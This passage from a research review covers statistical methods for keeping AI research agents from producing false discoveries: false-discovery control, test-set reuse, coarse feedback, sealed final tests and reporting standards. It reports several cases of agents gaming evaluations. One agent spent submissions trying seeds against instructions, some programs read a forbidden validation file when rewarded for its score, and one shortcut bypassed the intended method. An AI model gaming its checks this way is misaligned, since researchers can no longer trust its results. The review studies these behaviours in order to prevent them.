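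In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 ideas, of which 200 worked, a fixed 5% threshold found about 128 real effects, but 41% of its discoveries were false. LORD cut the false discovery rate to 1.1% but found only about 58 real effects. The system's types prevent a program from testing a hypothesis without updating the budget.

The budget limits false discoveries only if the p-values are valid. When Sargsyan tried five changes to a classifier on a small wine dataset, a common *t*-test gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass LORD's limits. The test had treated thirty overlapping splits of the same data as independent, much like counting prompts as runs. None of the five changes passed a valid permutation test on separate data. On a larger artificial dataset with 6,000 points, all three real improvements passed the valid test and both useless changes failed.

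E-values are another way to test an idea while results are still coming in. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the idea has no effect, so a large value is evidence of an effect. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the money a gambler holds after betting one dollar against "no effect". E-values from successive batches of runs multiply, so an idea that scores 5 and then 4 has a combined e-value of 20. The likelihood ratio for paired runs, described earlier, is an e-value.

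The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the *k* ideas with the largest e-values, where *k* is the largest number for which

*k* × (*k*-th largest e-value) / (number of ideas) ≥ 1/α.

With six ideas and a 5% target, the product of *k* and the *k*-th largest e-value must reach 120. If the e-values are 150, 70, 45, 10, 2 and 0.3, the product is 3 × 45 = 135 for the third idea and 4 × 10 = 40 for the fourth, so the researcher accepts the first three. The guarantee holds for any correlation between the ideas, but it requires more evidence. One standard conversion turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of only 5.

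Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used e-values to check claims about patterns in a model's behaviour, such as how often it draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. When language models searched for such patterns without statistical control, 40% to 95% of their discoveries were false. The researchers then reserved half of the queries for testing the proposed patterns on new outputs. This brought the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

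The paper's method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by correcting for the number of hypotheses the search actually tested rather than a maximum number set in advance. To keep the guarantee valid, the part that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a coarse range for each e-value. In experiments on synthetic data, language models and image generators, DISCO made more true discoveries than other methods with the same guarantee. The experiments all involved fixed models, where another query takes little compute, but testing a training method this way would require new training runs.

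### When an idea depends on earlier scores

All these corrections can fail if the agent uses earlier scores to design its next idea and then tests that idea on the same questions. For example, an agent that knows nothing about the subject could submit 500 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes/no questions and see the score for each set. If it reverses every set that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote over all 500, the vote will get about 71% of the test questions right but only 50% of new ones.

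A Bonferroni correction for 501 submissions would not catch this. The final score is more than 13 standard errors above chance, so it would pass even a correction for millions of submissions. The correction is valid only if the answers were chosen without knowledge of the test, but the agent used the test scores to build its answers. Retraining with new seeds doesn't help either, because the test questions stay the same.

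The simplest remedy is to give each idea its own test questions, as Sargsyan's system does, but this quickly uses up the data. Dividing 3,000 prompts among 115 ideas leaves 26 for each, so a sycophancy rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method for reusing one test set. In each round, an agent proposes several changes and learns only which one, if any, the system adopted. Its later proposals can therefore depend on the test only through these decisions, and researchers can count the possible sequences of decisions. With eight proposals per round and one adoption so far, there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible sequences before round 10. Each would lead to eight new proposals, so the statistical correction for that round covers 576 comparisons instead of eight.

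The researchers tested REUSE on the task of predicting the type of forest in an area. A small language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, and they repeated this search 30 times. The table gives the results with 2,000 test examples. A false adoption is an adopted change that did not improve accuracy on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for adopting a change | Adoptions in 30 searches | False adoptions | Average true gain |
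|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | about 390 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Bonferroni | about 39 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | about 96 | 0 | 7.0 points |

Picking the highest score produced an equally good classifier, so the false adoptions did little harm to the final product, but they would have misled anyone who wanted to know which changes helped.

Bonferroni also had no false adoptions, and with 10,000 test examples its gain was 6.9 points, close to REUSE's 7.2. REUSE's formula alone doesn't easily explain its advantage on the smaller test, because the formula sets stricter limits than Bonferroni for most of the 200 rounds. The experiment is stronger evidence for hiding the scores than for REUSE's way of dividing the error budget.

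### Showing agents less of the score

Pipelines often cap the number of submissions, but Wen and colleagues found that only very tight caps suppressed gaming. An agent can waste even a small allowance. In a trial described in the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Claude was allowed 20 submissions and told not to overfit, but it used the last 13 to try new seeds of one algorithm.

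Alternatively, the pipeline can reveal less with each submission. Rounding scores to the nearest few points hides small differences, which are mostly noise. Blum and Hardt proposed a stricter method, the Ladder, for public competitions in 2015. It releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far, so an agent learns little from its many failed attempts.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the feedback to one bit, which tells the agent only whether it beat its previous best. With 50 submissions and a seventh improvement as the latest, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. That sounds like a lot, but the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this number:

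margin = √(ln(2 × sequences / error rate) / (2 × test questions)).

With 5,000 questions, the 95% margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. If the agent saw every exact score, the same argument would give a margin of about 20 points. These margins are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors are usually much smaller.

In the experiments, agents running Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and training a reward model on human preferences. Agents restricted to one-bit feedback did as well on hidden data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents with full scores didn't visibly overfit either, so the results are better evidence that coarse feedback is harmless than that it is necessary.

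The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 saved results, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. To detect overfitting, the researchers summarised each strategy in at most 128 tokens (words or word fragments) and asked a fresh agent to reproduce it without the validation data. The fresh agent fell short in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64.

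Most of these tasks had at least 5,000 validation examples, while many alignment tests have only a few hundred prompts. With 300 prompts, the guaranteed margins would grow to about 10 and 19 points, so coarse feedback can't make up for a small test.

The reusable holdout, proposed by Dwork and colleagues in 2015, lets an agent ask more detailed questions. The software compares the agent's scores on the training data and the hidden data. If they roughly agree, it returns only the training score, which reveals very little about the hidden data. If they disagree, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and counts the answer against the agent's limit. The noise makes small gains harder to detect. Sargsyan instead chose separate test sets because their guarantee is exact.

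### One test on untouched data

After all selection ends, the researchers score the winning method once on data that no agent has queried. If they revise the method after seeing the result, they need new data for the next final test.

Instructions alone do not keep agents away from validation data. Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write training code, told it where the validation file was, and sometimes rewarded it only for validation accuracy. With that incentive, all working programs read the file, but none could when the operating system removed it from the program's environment. Programs written under ordinary instructions never tried to read it.

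Information can also leak through error messages. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had agents work on recordings of Quran recitation and found that its failure reports printed the expected answers. For a second study, the researchers removed the answers from the reports, froze a split of 151 training and 107 test recordings, and committed to three hypotheses. After each run, the researchers themselves scored the final program on the test recordings.

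The final test also has to be large enough to detect a problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents that saw only the training cases improved another agent. On the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases. The paper defends this as evidence that the improvement generalises. Its other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and the paper acknowledges that they could reveal little beyond gross failure.

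Testing on new questions from a similar source may not be enough to catch a false discovery. Wen and colleagues' agents discovered that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. Such shortcuts also worked on harder test questions meant to differ from the training data. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. For an alignment method, that means new prompts, a different kind of test and preferably another judge, as well as new training runs.

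### Trying to refute the result

The explanation for a gain can be wrong even after a clean final test. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents spend their effort trying to refute a claim before anyone publishes it. They asked two agents to analyse the same American health survey with opposite goals. One found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (*p* = 0.0006), and the other found no association (*p* = 0.855).

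The two results conflict less than they seem. The first agent reported the effect per 10 units of vitamin D and the second per single unit. Per single unit, the first estimate is −0.0045, which lies inside the second agent's interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060. The example still shows that an agent can choose an analysis that reaches the desired verdict. Fa and Culjak did not test their proposed remedy, but they point to POPPER, an existing system in which agents design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and combine the results as e-values.

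An adversarial agent could test an alignment method by removing the component thought to produce the improvement and retraining, or by looking for prompts on which the method makes the model worse. These experiments need the same noise estimates and confirmation runs as the original claim. Otherwise, an agent that tries enough attacks will eventually appear to refute a good method by chance.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, introduced a formal audit called the Discovery Certification Protocol. Before the research starts, the team registers the task, the budget and the analysis. The result must then beat a baseline on sealed data. Next, fresh agents get the same starting information and budget, but none of the new measurements, and try to reach the same score. A single success refutes the claim that the result depended on the research. An optional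 last stage compares agents that receive true experimental feedback with agents that receive uninformative messages.

The team tried the protocol on choosing database indexes, controlling a simulated catalyst, and predicting how modelling choices affect accuracy on two real datasets, one about yachts and one about radar signals. The database and catalyst results passed all three stages. On each real dataset, none of 96 fresh agents matched the original result, which puts a fresh agent's chance of matching it below 4.7% with 99% confidence. This is less impressive because the original agent had measured eight of the 16 values in its answer, and the fresh agents had to guess them.

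Neither real-data result passed the last stage. When new agents repeated the research with true feedback, they reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts for the yachts and 16 of 30 for the radar signals. So a result can be real and hard to reach without experiments, yet come from a better-than-usual run of the research process. The researchers ran all the audits themselves, but a formal certificate would require an independent authority.

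### Keeping leads that fail the test

Strict control makes the agent miss many good ideas. In the two-stage design it misses about 37 of 50, most of which are rejected after a single run. In a new field, missing a breakthrough might matter more than following a few false leads.

Screening can use a looser threshold than confirmation, because a false lead at the screening stage uses only eight more runs, whereas a false confirmed result can mislead other teams. In the table, only the screening threshold varies, and confirmation always uses eight runs at the 1% level.

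| Screening threshold, in standard deviations | Ideas kept | Total runs | Real improvements accepted | False improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 61 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1.28 | 115 | 1,900 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 219 | 2,700 | 20 | 2 |
| 0 | 517 | 5,100 | 29 | 5 |

With the loosest screen, tightening the confirmation threshold from 1% to 0.2% would cut the false improvements back to about one and still leave 20 real ones. This takes more computing, so the right screen depends on how important it is to avoid missing a good idea.

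*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) recommends the same division of labour, in which a measure of progress that takes few resources guides the search and protected validation determines what counts as a discovery. The paper offers this as a position and lists the experiments that could prove it wrong, including tests of whether protected validation reduces false discoveries.

Agents can also keep building on an unconfirmed idea, as long as nobody reports it as an improvement. Failing the screen doesn't refute an idea, and someone can use the log to return to it later. Each return is another test and has to be included in the correction for multiple testing.

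*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) found that stronger checks did not raise the quality of discoveries. It kept the agent that proposed ideas fixed and varied only the strength of the checks, in two domains and with the analysis registered in advance. An analysis added afterwards suggests that the mix of agents proposing the ideas mattered more. The two-stage design is also limited by the quality of the ideas it tests. If only 10 of the 1,000 ideas were good instead of 50, it would still accept about one false improvement, but only three real ones.

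## What a report of an improvement should state

Readers who see only the finished paper can't tell a real improvement from a lucky one unless the paper states the number of runs, what differed between them, and how many other ideas the researchers tried. Conferences and journals ask for some of this information, but their rules omit much of it.

### Conference and journal rules

NeurIPS asks authors a more detailed question about statistics than ICML or ICLR, the other two best-known general machine learning conferences. Authors must include a checklist with their paper, answer yes, no or not applicable to each question, and justify each answer in a sentence or two. In the 2026 version, they must say whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. They should also state the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", how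 they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

An author can meet all these conditions without repeating a training run. For example, correctly labeled error bars calculated from 1,000 test prompts qualify. Answering the question also doesn't require stating the number of runs. Under the instructions, authors may answer no and give "too computationally expensive" as the reason.

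The NeurIPS checklist also asks how authors chose their training settings and whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on "preliminary or failed experiments". The second question comes closest to asking how many ideas the authors tried, but a total in GPU-hours doesn't show whether the extra compute went into one large failure or 200 small variations. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, used by the language-processing conference in 2021, required "the exact number of training and evaluation runs" for results that involved several experiments, such as a search over settings.

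ICML and ICLR ask for less. In 2024, ICML asked for error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". Its 2026 author instructions encourage authors to submit code but do not mention seeds or error bars. That year's review form asks reviewers more generally whether the claims are well supported and the experiments well designed. For its 2027 conference, ICLR strongly encourages, but does not require, a paragraph that tells readers where to find the details needed to reproduce the work.

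The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* does not require a specific number of training runs. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether "accurate and convincing evidence" supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or "adjust (reduce) their claims".

The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) gave its reviewers much stricter instructions in 2025. RLC told them to look for papers that omit the number of seeds, present a standard deviation as a confidence interval, or tune only the new method. It warned that "3 trials is often insufficient for statistical claims", but added that one run can be enough "to support the right claim". Reviewers were not to excuse weak statistics because other accepted papers had them too. A paper that reported three runs but needed more to support its claims could expect a rejection, because the process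 left no time to review new experiments.

Reporting rules don't help with results that nobody submits. NeurIPS now lets authors select negative results as a contribution type. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a long-running challenge to reproduce published results also became an official track of the 2026 conference.

### Official guidance and a contest rule

Government guidance mostly covers tests of finished models. In early 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and divides them into three stages, ending with analysis and reporting.

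Another NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores and estimate each question's difficulty. Researchers comparing alignment methods could extend these statistical models with levels for the training run and the base model.

An international network of government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover how to interpret results.

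The NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, has a clearer rule about repeated runs. Because the loss varies between runs, entrants must provide enough training logs to show at *p* < 0.01 that their average loss meets the target. The number of runs needed depends on how far the average loss is below the target. With a one-sided *t*-test, three runs must beat the target by an average of 4.0 standard deviations, five runs by 1.7, and ten runs by 0.9.

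Alignment researchers could use the same kind of rule for a fixed target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. It would be harder to apply when comparing two methods, because both averages are uncertain. The contest rule also doesn't correct for unsuccessful ideas that entrants tried first. It is practical partly because each run takes only minutes.

### What papers report in practice

No one appears to have published an audit of how many alignment papers give seeds, error bars or significance tests. Studies of neighbouring fields suggest that reporting is patchy. Card and colleagues found too few language-processing papers that reported variation between training runs, and Ding and colleagues found no released seeds or execution records for most of the automated research systems they examined.

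An audit would need to take a random sample of alignment papers and record whether "three seeds" meant three training runs or three samples of answers from one model. Counting papers with error bars would mix the two.

### Nine things to report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of training runs per method | This is the sample size for a claim about the method. |
| What varied between runs | New fine-tuning seeds don't show how the method works on other base models, and new sampling seeds don't test training at all. |
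| Every run's score | An average can hide a failed run or two clusters of scores. |
| What the error bar measures | The same scores can produce a short bar or a long one. |
| Tuning runs for each method | Extra tuning can account for the whole gain. |
| Ideas and variants tried earlier | The best of many scores is usually too high. |
| How and when the researchers chose the final method | Scores used to choose a method can't also confirm it. |
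| Failed runs and how the analysis treated them | Leaving them out can make an unreliable method look stable. |
| Smallest difference the study could detect | "No significant difference" may only mean that there were too few runs. |

Unlabelled error bars are easy to misread. Suppose three runs score 20%, 24% and 28%. The researcher could report 24 ± 4 (the standard deviation), 24 ± 2.3 (the standard error) or 24 ± 9.9 (the 95% confidence interval). All three are correct, but the longest bar is more than four times the length of the shortest.

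Shoeb and colleagues show that full reporting takes little space. They list the seed, accuracy and savings for all 96 runs in their main experiments, and state that their ± figures are standard deviations, not significance tests. Readers can match the runs by seed, as Shoeb and colleagues did, to get a 95% interval of ±0.41 points around the 0.18-point loss of accuracy. The interval would be about ±0.6 points if calculated from only the averages and standard deviations.

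They also disclose a correction to an earlier version of the paper, which reported that their method saved only 1.8% of the targeted calculations on one type of network. They traced this to an outdated configuration, reran the experiment and got 54%. Because the correction favours their own method, it deserves extra scrutiny, so it matters that they explained the change and kept the original files.

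Krishnamachari recommends that papers also show where their method doesn't help. For an alignment method, that could mean listing the base models on which harmful answers became more common.

### What a research agent should add

When AI agents run the search, the most important additions to the report are the numbers of ideas proposed, runs started, runs that crashed, repeats of the same configuration, and scores returned to the agents. The report should also state the noise floor, the rule for accepting a method, and which runs and test data the researchers reserved for confirmation. It should include the agents' instructions, because changing the prompt strongly affected the conclusions of the AI analysts that Bertran and colleagues studied.

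Software should produce these figures directly from the log of attempts. An agent's own summary isn't enough, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's test showed. An automatic statement could read:

> The agents proposed 212 methods and started 540 training runs, of which 31 crashed. They received 1,460 scores on the development prompts. The selected method had the highest average in screening. We then trained eight new models with it, using new seeds, and scored each once on prompts the agents had never queried.

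Conferences have started asking authors about their use of AI, but not about these counts. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose whether AI helped propose hypotheses, design experiments, implement methods or interpret results. Authors could comply by writing that an agent proposed the method, without mentioning the 211 other methods.

### Rewriting a weak claim

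Suppose a paper says, "Our method cuts deception by 6 points." As Krishnamachari notes about a similar claim in computing, a reader can't tell whether this is a general improvement, one lucky seed or the result of an unrealistic test. The authors could write this instead, if they had done the work:

> We trained each of ten base models once with each method, using the same seed for both runs. On 1,000 new prompts, the rate of deceptive answers averaged 24% with the standard method and 18% with ours, a reduction of 6 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.4, paired *t*-test across base models). The rate fell for nine base models and rose by 3 points for the tenth. We chose our method from 40 variants using other base models, seeds and prompts. Each method had 12 tuning runs. No runs failed, and the appendix lists every score. The study had 80% power to detect a reduction of about 5 points.

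The abstract needs only one sentence: "Across ten base models, our method reduced deceptive answers by an average of 6 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.4)." The longer version in the body of the paper helps readers find the remaining weaknesses. For example, they might ask whether the ten base models came from only two developers, or whether the judge could reliably recognise deception.

### Reading a paper with three seeds

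Many papers report much less. For example, a paper might give deception rates of 24 ± 4 for the old method and 18 ± 3 for the new one, "over three seeds". The reader first has to check whether the seeds refer to separate training runs.

With three trained models per method, the meaning of the ± sign makes a big difference. The calculations in the table use Welch's *t*-test, with any 95% intervals taken to be from the *t* distribution.

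| Meaning of ± | 95% interval for the 6-point reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | −2.3 to 14.3 points | 0.11 |
| Standard error | −8.3 to 20.3 points | 0.30 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.7 to 9.3 points | 0.008 |

If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the gap is √((4² + 3²)/3) ≈ 2.9 points. The gap is about 2.1 times this, but with so few runs it would have to be about 2.9 times to be significant. When the two spreads are similar and each method has three unpaired runs, a quicker test of significance is whether the gap exceeds about 2.3 standard deviations, or about 3.9 standard errors of one method's average.

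A very small standard deviation from three runs is suspect, because three runs can agree by chance. The reader can instead use a figure from similar work. Refusal rates, for example, seem to vary by roughly 2 to 4 points between runs on one base model. If deception varies about as much and the true standard deviation is 3 points, averages of three runs need to differ by 4.8 points to be significant. If it is 4 points, they need to differ by 6.4, so a 6-point gap would no longer be enough.

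If a paper compares eight methods on the same test with three runs each and their spreads look similar, pooling the variances lowers the required gap from about 2.3 standard deviations to 1.7.

An average and a standard deviation can sometimes reveal a failed run. Suppose a paper reports a harmful-answer rate of 14 ± 21%, where 21 is the standard deviation. Rates can't be negative, so the only way to get these figures from three runs is for one model to have scored about 38% and the other two to have averaged about 2%. The method may usually work very well and occasionally fail badly, which the average of 14% doesn't convey. (NeurIPS warns authors against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values such as these.)

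The reader should also look for signs that the reported result was selected from several variants. If the p-value is 0.008 and the appendix mentions a dozen variants, the chance that at least one useless variant would do this well in the right direction is roughly 5%, compared with 0.4% for a single planned test. If the paper doesn't give the number of variants tried, the reader can't make this correction and should treat the gain as a promising lead until someone repeats it with new runs.

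### Cost, small laboratories and ritual

Most of the reporting list adds little expense, because authors already know how many models they trained, what their error bars show and how they chose the method. The most common objection is that more training runs are expensive, but a team that can afford only one run can still report everything else and limit its claim to the models it trained.

Requiring many runs could also exclude small laboratories, since only a few companies could afford ten runs of a large model. But excusing teams from repeat runs because of cost favors the teams with the most expensive runs. It is fairer to limit each claim to what the evidence supports. A university group with six pairs of runs on small models can have better evidence for its method than a company with one run on a large model. To show that the method works at large scale, the group would still need more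 compute or a partner willing to repeat the experiment, however well it reports its results.

A third objection is that statistical rules become a ritual. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, whose question about error bars grew into detailed instructions in 2024. The concern is reasonable, because an author can satisfy the checklist with error bars computed from test prompts and leave readers more confident than they should be. A strict 5% significance threshold would also reward researchers who try several analyses or add runs until a result passes.

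However, one of the additions Recht quotes addresses this problem by requiring authors to state what their error bars capture. Conferences could make the question more useful by asking for the number of training runs and every run's score. Readers could use those figures even if the paper contained no significance test, and anyone who distrusts the authors' analysis could do their own.
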